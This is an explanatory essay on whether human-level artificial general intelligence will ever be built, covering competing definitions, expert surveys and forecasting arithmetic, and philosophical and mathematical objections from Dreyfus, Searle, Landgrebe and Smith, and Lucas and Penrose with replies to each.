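# Will human-level artificial general intelligence ever be achieved? The arguments, the surveys and what AI leaders have said

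## What artificial general intelligence means, and what the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Human-level intelligence has been an aim of AI research since the Dartmouth conference started the field in 1956. Several large companies now pursue it openly, though researchers and companies disagree about where the threshold lies. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Within days, Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

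### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could take over nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed the same phrase as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's article. The book came out in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history and quotes the book's description of AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve varied problems in varied contexts and can learn to solve problems they did not know at the start. That description sets no human standard, so a machine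 could meet it while performing well below a person.

For these early researchers, the term was about generality, and they expected superhuman machines to come later. Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces how the two ideas merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence or consciousness. But how well a system performs is separate from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does little else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas argues that, judged on breadth alone, AGI arrived when machines acquired language, a claim he and Peter Norvig also made in 2023.

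### The main definitions

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists can measure paid work, but under this definition artistic or emotional abilities count only to the extent that people pay for them. The company has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that nobody can test this without first specifying which humans, which tasks and which tools. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April 2026, still centred on AGI, but did not define the term.

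The term AGI also had contractual force for a time. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents under which OpenAI had to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Declaring it would have cut off Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, from the resulting technology. A company could reach that profit threshold with quite ordinary software. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term no longer has any contractual effect. He now calls it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

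In *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. They compared nine earlier definitions, then graded systems separately on breadth (narrow or general) and depth. The depth levels are Emerging (about the level of an unskilled human), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). A general system's level is the minimum it achieves over most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise its grade. It must be able to learn new skills, but it need not have a body or have been deployed. Morris and colleagues judged that most older ideas of AGI fit the Competent level, while OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional better.

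The two-valued scale for breadth has drawn criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced it with five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, rather than skill itself. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet controls for knowledge and practice because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalizes. A high score on familiar work would therefore satisfy OpenAI's definition but would not show intelligence in Chollet's sense.

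Surveys use other terms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The fuller instructions, reprinted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), exclude tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and include the line "Think feasibility, not adoption." Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the matching term for occupations. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), set a much lower standard for HLMI, asking about machines that could handle most professions at least as well as an ordinary person.

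| Definition | What would count as success | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Which humans; whether physical work counts; whether the systems must be in use |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | At least the median skilled adult's performance on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Which tasks belong on the list |
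| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Human-like efficiency in turning limited knowledge and practice into new skills | The score at which a system would qualify |
| HLMI in the surveys since 2016 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Whether respondents think of manual tasks |
| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans | Whether respondents picture machines that exist or machines in use |
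| HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical human | Which professions make up "most" |

Small changes in wording greatly change the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that the date by which researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI, although the two seem to be nearly the same event, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Framing may explain the difference. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or taken "automation" to mean adoption.

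Verdicts on existing systems vary in the same way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tested the claim against competing definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only where the definition was based on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, a psychometric test battery and Chollet's measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. It also predates Astra.

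A precise claim about AGI needs several things written down. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, sets them out: a family of tasks, the frequency with which each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of computing power, time and tools. The generality of a system A is then its average score over the mix of tasks,

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with each task τ drawn from the mix μ,

where Π is the score and B the budget. Majumdar also gives a stricter version, the score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction δ of tasks. The two can diverge badly. A system that does 90% of tasks perfectly and fails completely at the other 10% has an average of 0.9, but with δ at 5% its guaranteed score is zero. People who look at the same machine and disagree about whether it is "general" are sometimes just looking at these different numbers.

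A capable system could also exist well before it has large effects on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, distinguishes between the first existence of a capable system, its deployment in ordinary products and work, and the start of measurable change in society. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, although software can spread much faster than motors. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). In the wave that *Experts and Superforecasters Update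 Their AI Timelines* describes, panelists forecast the arrival of AGI and, separately, AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Present methods

Most current claims about AGI concern large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. To predict well across much of the internet, a model must learn grammar and a good deal about the world, which is why, as Musser explains, training on one task yields a system that can attempt almost any question. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason in steps and act.

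Scaling means improving the same kind of model by making it larger and giving it more computing power and data. Performance has risen with these inputs in a fairly regular way, and Sarma and colleagues count that regularity among the evidence with real predictive value for forecasting. But experts who look at the same curves disagree about whether they lead to every ability that humans have.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools or a computer. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what actions it can take. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, because that is what people use. They admit that this is awkward, because a model can then be rated more intelligent when only its harness has changed.

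Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark loses much of its value once its questions appear in training data, so Burnell and colleagues want private test questions covering ten mental faculties, including memory, learning, attention and social cognition. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The earlier DeepMind levels use adults who already have the relevant skill, which is a harder standard. For example, a system could draft contracts better than the median adult but much worse than the median lawyer.

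### Four questions that people often run together

Whether AGI is possible in principle is a question for philosophy, mathematics and physics. If some feature of human thought is beyond any machine, more spending will not produce human-level AGI.

Someone can firmly believe that AGI is possible and still think there is a fair chance that it will never be built. Governments might forbid it, a war or an economic collapse might end the work, or the cost might stay too high.

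Whether present methods will be enough is an engineering question about large language models, scaling and the tools developers attach to them. The line between present and new methods is blurry, since today's models already use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, and people may disagree over whether a model with a new kind of memory still counts as a present method.

When AGI will come is the question that surveys and company leaders mostly answer, and the answer means little until they name the bar.

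A proof of impossibility would settle all four. Doubts about present methods settle much less, because AGI could come from a method that nobody has devised yet. Goertzel, for example, has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark, but he calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and belongs to a group that always expected machines to pass it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how engineers now build these systems. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason much better.

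A little arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. Let s be the probability that present methods lead to AGI, and r the probability that some other method does so eventually if they fail. Then

P(ever) = s + (1 − s) × r.

If s is 20% and r is 80%, the chance that AGI ever arrives is 84%. If someone becomes certain that language models are a dead end, s drops to zero, but the total falls only to 80%. A sceptic who thinks language models will not produce AGI therefore needs a separate argument for a low r to conclude that nobody will ever build it. The failure of present methods could be part of that argument if the reason they failed also applied to other machines. Their failure would also push back the expected date of AGI, perhaps by a long way.

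### Splitting a forecast into two factors

Any forecast of the form "AGI by year t" combines a belief about whether with a belief about when:

P(AGI by year t) = P(ever) × P(by t, given that it ever comes).

The equation holds because anything that arrives by year t has arrived at some time. It is useful because a low number on the left can have two different causes. The figures below are invented.

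| Forecaster | P(ever) | P(by 2040, given that it ever comes) | P(by 2040) | P(ever), if 2040 passes without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AGI will ever come | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Doubts that it will come soon | 80% | 10% | 8% | 78% |
| Optimist | 95% | 80% | 76% | 79% |

The two sceptics give the same forecast for 2040, so a survey that asked only about that year could not distinguish them, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Evidence of rapid progress bears mainly on the timing factor, so it should change the second sceptic's forecast a great deal. The first already thinks AGI would come quickly if it were possible, and will revise the forecast only on evidence that it is possible. The last column shows each forecaster's view if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040. The first sceptic has almost ruled it out, the second has barely changed position, and the optimist,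 despite being badly wrong about the date, still thinks AGI more likely than not.

Survey questions can hide the first factor. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would reach a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who puts P(ever) at 40% cannot name a year for 50% or 90%, and a median date computed only from people who named a year would leave that person out. The later HLMI questions told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", which rules out war and collapse. The answers are therefore conditional probabilities, and anyone who thinks such a disruption is likely would need to lower them to get a forecast of what will happen. The FAOL questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* did not include this instruction.

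## Philosophical arguments over whether a machine can match the human mind

Anyone who puts P(ever) near zero needs a reason that applies to every machine, including those nobody has designed yet. Philosophers have offered several such reasons since the 1950s. The case they have to answer is short:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. A computer, or some other artificial system, can imitate what a physical system does or match its function by different means.
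3. Nothing marks the human level as a ceiling.
4. So a machine can reach general intelligence at the human level or above it.

The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. But the brain is living tissue with a very long evolutionary history, so its existence alone does not show that a computer could do the same work, or that engineers could ever find out how. Whether human intelligence is a ceiling matters only for machines that surpass people, since a machine could equal a human even if nothing could do better. The question is still important because OpenAI's charter and the HLMI surveys both define their targets as better than human performance. The surveys also set a condition on cost, which no argument about brains can settle.

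### Why it should be possible

The claim about computation goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also pointed out that digital computers are universal. With enough storage and speed, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in steps between a finite number of distinct states, if it is given a table of those steps. Engineers therefore don't need a new kind of hardware for each new kind of task.

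One objection is that a digital computer cannot mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system does not move in distinct steps and a small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. Turing answered with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of about 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then struggle to tell the two machines apart. To match a system's performance, a computer has to give the right sort of answer about as often as the original does, but not necessarily the same answer on the same occasion.

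Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered two, taking "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws. He adds that people will one day be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

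The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Chalmers allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce intelligence. Its success on Earth is poor evidence against that, because any creature able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rare such planets are. The emulation argument doesn't depend on luck, but it assumes that the brain is physical in every respect that affects behaviour, so someone who believes that a nonphysical mind steers the body can reject it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it moves the body in ways no machine could reproduce.

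He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics permits. Humans might still be at a local peak, where every small change makes things worse. But intelligence can vary in many directions, and designers can jump to a very different design, while evolution moves in small steps.

### What could stop AGI even if it is possible

Chalmers predicts AI within centuries only "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Wars and shortages of energy or money are situational defeaters, while government bans and a loss of interest in building AI are motivational ones. He keeps the definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents AI, the prediction would be true by definition.

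He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not block the research, because a foreign power might then develop AGI first. A defeater would also have to be permanent to make the answer "never". A war that set technology back two hundred years would only postpone AGI, and a ban would have to hold in every country indefinitely.

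This gives P(ever) two parts of its own:

P(ever) = P(people are able to build AGI) × P(nothing stops them for good, given that they are able).

Someone who is 95% sure that human-level AI can be built, and sees a 20% chance that development will halt permanently before it is, should put the probability of ever achieving it at 76%. In 2010, Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

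### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs worked by applying explicit logical rules to symbols. He argued that human skill does not rely on such rules. An experienced driver slows down for a child near the kerb without consulting a rule, and could only partly explain how afterwards. The driver notices what is relevant because they have a body, have needs, and grew up among other people. A programmer who tried to write all of this down would need rules for applying the rules, then more rules for those.

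Turing had already considered a similar objection, with the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. He agreed that no rule book could cover every such case. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern a person's body whether or not the person knows them. Someone without a complete set of rules of conduct may still be a physical system governed by laws of behaviour. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus could accept this. Dreyfus denied that the brain is a rule-following symbol system, but he left room for it to be another sort of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units, which people can build.

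Large language models are networks of this sort, and programmers don't write their skills down as rules. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticized, but that part of his case has little force against machines that learn.

His point about the body has lasted better. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) takes up the related worry that a language model's symbols connect only to other symbols, whereas people build their concepts by handling the things that words refer to. Bakshi concludes that scaling alone cannot produce AGI, which leaves open whether other methods could. Engineers can give a machine cameras and limbs. Turing suggested buying it the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them, though he cited Helen Keller as evidence that a pupil can learn without the usual senses if teacher and pupil can communicate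 both ways. If intelligence does need a body, AGI may not be possible until robots improve.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) argues that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a closed room with a large rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes those back. With good enough rules, his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does in the room, so running the program does not give it understanding either.

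Critics usually reply that Searle is only one component, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. His critics then say that his head would contain two minds, only one of which understands Chinese. Philosophers remain divided over this exchange, but the prospects for AGI do not depend on who is right, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker and so cannot show that no machine could.

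By 1950 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had made a similar complaint, that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and explains why a winter's day would not do. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers, since a sceptic who demands to experience the machine's thoughts has no such evidence that other people think either. Chalmers defines intelligence, for his purposes, by behaviour, because systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

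A lack of understanding might eventually lead to bad answers, but that is a prediction about performance and needs its own evidence. Searle's thought experiment doesn't provide any, because the room he described never gives bad answers.

### Organisms and their opportunities

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that the present algorithmic approach limits what AI can do and puts AGI out of reach. They say general intelligence depends on noticing and exploiting affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver turns screws, for example, but it can also open a paint tin, wedge a door or scratch a message on a wall. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new purposes keep creating new ones. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities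 its designers defined beforehand. In their view, living things escape that limit because they have to keep themselves going, which gives them goals of their own and makes parts of the world matter to them.

The fact that nobody can list every use of a screwdriver does not show that an algorithm cannot find unlisted ones. A short grammar generates endlessly many sentences that nobody has written down, and a robot that can control the angle and force of its grip can already make the movements for uses its builders never considered. Roli and colleagues could fairly object that being able to make a movement is different from noticing that it would help. But how well a machine notices such things depends on how well it searches and learns, and the lack of a complete list does not settle that. Turing made the related point that a learning machine's basic rules of operation stay fixed while learning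 changes other rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". A designer can therefore fix the learning procedure without fixing everything the machine will later find useful.

The argument about goals is harder to dismiss, since present AI systems do not have to keep themselves alive. Still, the HLMI surveys and DeepMind's levels are based on what a system can do, regardless of whose goals it pursues. The argument's conclusion also applies only to algorithms, so it would not cover an artificial organism that maintained itself.

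### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

The most detailed recent attempt to prove AGI impossible comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), count a system as AGI if it equals or exceeds human intelligence, or copes with the human world about as well as people do. They hold that no machine will ever reach the general cognitive performance even of a crow. They agree with Dreyfus about rule-based programs, but they rest their own case on mathematics, and they accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. In simplified form the argument runs:

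1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

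"Complex" is a technical term here. In a review for the journal *Dialectica*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that define a complex system. It changes its own elements and boundaries over time. Its elements play different roles, and several basic physical forces act in it at once. An outside energy supply keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its interface with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so small initial differences grow large. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that its average behavior over time need not match the average across all its possible states. The weather and the stock market are typical examples.

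The formal part of the argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) illustrates a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across all players, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. A single player who wins and loses equally often gets a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. If that player starts with $100, about 50 cents is left after a hundred rounds, while the average over all possible players exceeds $13,000 because a very few become immensely rich.

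They connect this to machine learning as follows. A training algorithm adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the correct output and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model was. Developers treat this number as an estimate of the error the model will make in use, which is reasonable only if the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that they never do, because human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, so nobody can sample them adequately.

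This argument has a gap, because a process can be non-ergodic and still very easy to model. In Peters's gamble the odds and multipliers never change, so a learner who had watched a few hundred rounds would know all there is to know about the next one. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on that lack of patterns, and they would have to show that human life lacks them to the necessary degree. Language, law, medicine and most paid work are full of repetition. Where the distributions do differ, the mathematics removes a guarantee of good performance, which people also lack, but it does not show that a machine must fail.

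### Their reply to critics in 2026

Defenders of AGI often cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems prove only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. They add that the theorems assume a fixed function and bounded inputs, whereas people keep meeting new situations. These objections are correct, and the theorems do not prove that a network can learn to be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith accept that what networks can represent is not the limiting factor.

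They then turn to a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They answer that the principle is a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all of that. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through an open environment and would not predict that environment.

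The last remark does not rule out human-level performance, because a living person also follows a single path through an open environment and cannot predict it. Human-level performance requires only that a machine do what a competent adult does, and an exact simulation of such an adult, given the usual sensory input, would do that.

Landgrebe and Smith are plainly right about measurement, but the point weakens their case. They write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known". The obstacle is then what people can find out, and such limits often shift. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already raised this objection to their book. In the book, they say they mean mathematical impossibility and give the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually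 stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He finds an argument that current methods fail, and an appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that better ones would come. Physicists before Newton could have said much the same about motion. Rapaport also points out that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes such systems as "algorithmic".

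### From "cannot be modelled" to "cannot be matched"

A machine might perform as well as a human brain even if nobody ever models a brain exactly. Simon points out that "emulation" can mean either copying a particular mind or making a new mind of the same general type. Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do, even though no model will predict the exact minute and square mile in which a particular hurricane out at sea will make landfall. Someone who hopes to live on as a computer program may need an exact copy of their mind, but a company that wants an artificial lawyer does not need a replica of any existing lawyer.

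Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system diverges from reality exponentially fast. That rules out predicting what a given person will say a year from now. But identical twins also diverge, and both remain intelligent. Turing's imitation of the differential analyser also gave different particular answers from the original and was still a good match.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument against AGI calls for models that are "adequate" and "synoptic", and it looks sound only if the meaning of those terms shifts between its premises. Rapaport takes them to mean perfect or nearly so, while Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes them to mean accurate enough to be reliable in the context where someone needs the model. It is easy to believe that no perfect model of a brain will ever exist, but there is no reason to think AGI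 needs one. AGI may well need models that are accurate enough for the job, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that every such approximation is permanently out of reach.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with the complex systems around them, whereas a computer could do so only by modelling those systems adequately, which it cannot. Simon doubts that people cope so well. They cannot handle a hurricane by thought alone, for example, and their best tools for dealing with one are computer models, flawed as they are. If those models are good enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they are not, humans do not cope either and a machine need not do so to equal them. Landgrebe and Smith maintain that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", but a brain has a long evolutionary history and years of upbringing behind it. And if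 a physical system such as the brain can respond suitably without solving the equations that describe its surroundings, it is unclear why an artificial one would have to solve them.

Even if intelligence requires a complex system, Simon sees no reason why engineers could not build one. A neural network in training already has several of the seven features: its parameters evolve, and the process is non-ergodic because it gets stuck in particular regions of the space of possible settings. Engineers can also grow programmable clusters of living nerve cells. Landgrebe and Smith reject such non-machine systems as well, arguing that people cannot engineer what they cannot model. But breeders produced new kinds of dog long before anyone knew about genes.

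The weakest premise may be that emulating the human neurocognitive system is the only way to AGI. Chalmers lists machine learning and artificial evolution as other routes, and neither requires a designer to understand the result. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Developers of large language models did not begin with a model of the brain.

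The argument has already been tested on conversation. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith called it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately in any given conversation. In 2023 Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably did respond that way, although he agreed with them that it did not understand what it was saying. *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do* (2024), their reply to a set of commentaries on the book, stresses that language models merely compute likely strings of symbols and "do not know anything". That may be true, but the book's claim was about performance rather than understanding.

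In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the benchmark scores that companies publish, though they concede that a flawed test proves nothing about what is possible. They predict that tests continually updated with unseen material will show that machines cannot handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message a user types is a new sequence, and models regularly answer such messages sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would need to define it before anyone could test the prediction. The defensible part of their argument is that a system trained on past examples can go wrong without warning when circumstances change. That is a reason to expect unreliability, but it does not support the claim that machines will never match the human mind.

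### Which arguments would rule out what

The table takes each argument at full strength, as if it were sound.

| Argument | Human-level performance | Understanding or consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on tacit skill and the body | Ruled out for rule-following programs and perhaps for machines without bodies | Ruled out for the same machines |
| Searle's Chinese room | Allowed | Ruled out for anything that has only its program to thank for its answers |
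| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on affordances | Ruled out for algorithms, but not for artificial organisms | Not the main issue |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | Ruled out for every machine | Ruled out as well, partly on separate grounds |
| A nonphysical mind that steers the body | Ruled out if no artificial system can reproduce what that mind does | Ruled out on the same condition |

Landgrebe and Smith draw a separate part of their case from Searle. They argue that a computer has a mental life only in the eyes of the people who use it, just as a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. Even if they are right, this places no limit on how well the computer works. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose do argue for such a limit, using Gödel's theorem to try to show that people can do something no computer can.

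A single machine that performed at human level would refute any argument that such performance is impossible, though it would not refute Searle's argument. Some philosophers think that such machines already exist. Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) drew attention to an article in which Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues from machine learning and linguistics answer yes. If they are right, every argument against human-level performance by a computer contains a mistake, even if no one has found it. Landgrebe and Smith would say that the four use too low a standard for human-level intelligence.

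## Mathematical proofs and physical limits offered against AGI

A valid proof that AGI is impossible would settle the question, because better engineering cannot overturn a theorem. Landgrebe and Smith claimed that AGI is mathematically impossible but did not give such a proof. Several other writers start from established theorems, and the dispute is over whether the assumptions behind those theorems hold for the machines that companies build and for the people those machines would have to match.

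*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the theory of computation to distinguish the kinds of obstacle to AGI that a theorem could establish. A task is uncomputable if no program can do it, however long it runs. It is intractable if programs can do it, but the time they need grows so steeply with the size of the problem that nobody could wait for the result. It is unlearnable if a fast program for it exists, but no feasible amount of data would lead a training process to that program. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of objections to language models are claims about learnability, even when they sound like claims about what computers can do at all.

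### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so explicit that a computer could check any proof written in them. For any formal system F that can express basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that means "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. F would then have proved both G and its opposite, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

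The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989, argued that this separates people from computers. In outline:

1. Suppose that some program F produces exactly the mathematical statements that a human mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, and the mathematician knows that it is.
3. F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's proof, and so knows that G is true.
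5. The mathematician has therefore established something that F cannot, so F was not a complete description after all, and no other program could be one either.

The problem is in the second step. Gödel's proof establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, someone has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas and Penrose need people to be able to establish their own consistency, and the theorem gives no reason to think they can.

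*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) summarizes the standard reply, that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound, and traces this line of objection back to Turing. The history of mathematics supports it. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical axioms he thought were secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they contradicted each other. A mathematician would also have to recognize F as a description of their own reasoning. Someone handed a program of many billions of lines might be unable to tell that it described them, let alone whether it was consistent.

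*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on changing ideas about what computers can do, quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". Someone who thinks the mind is a program can accept this conclusion, because the program might be sound without anyone being able to know it, or it might make mistakes and correct many of them later. Penrose finds both possibilities hard to believe, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out either.

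The second possibility fairly describes large language models, which guess and make mistakes. Gödel's limit applies to a machine that asserts only what follows from a fixed, consistent set of axioms. Even such a machine would fail only on certain sentences, which seldom matter in practice. Any limits Gödel's theorem places on AI systems did not prevent them from proving several famous open conjectures in 2026.

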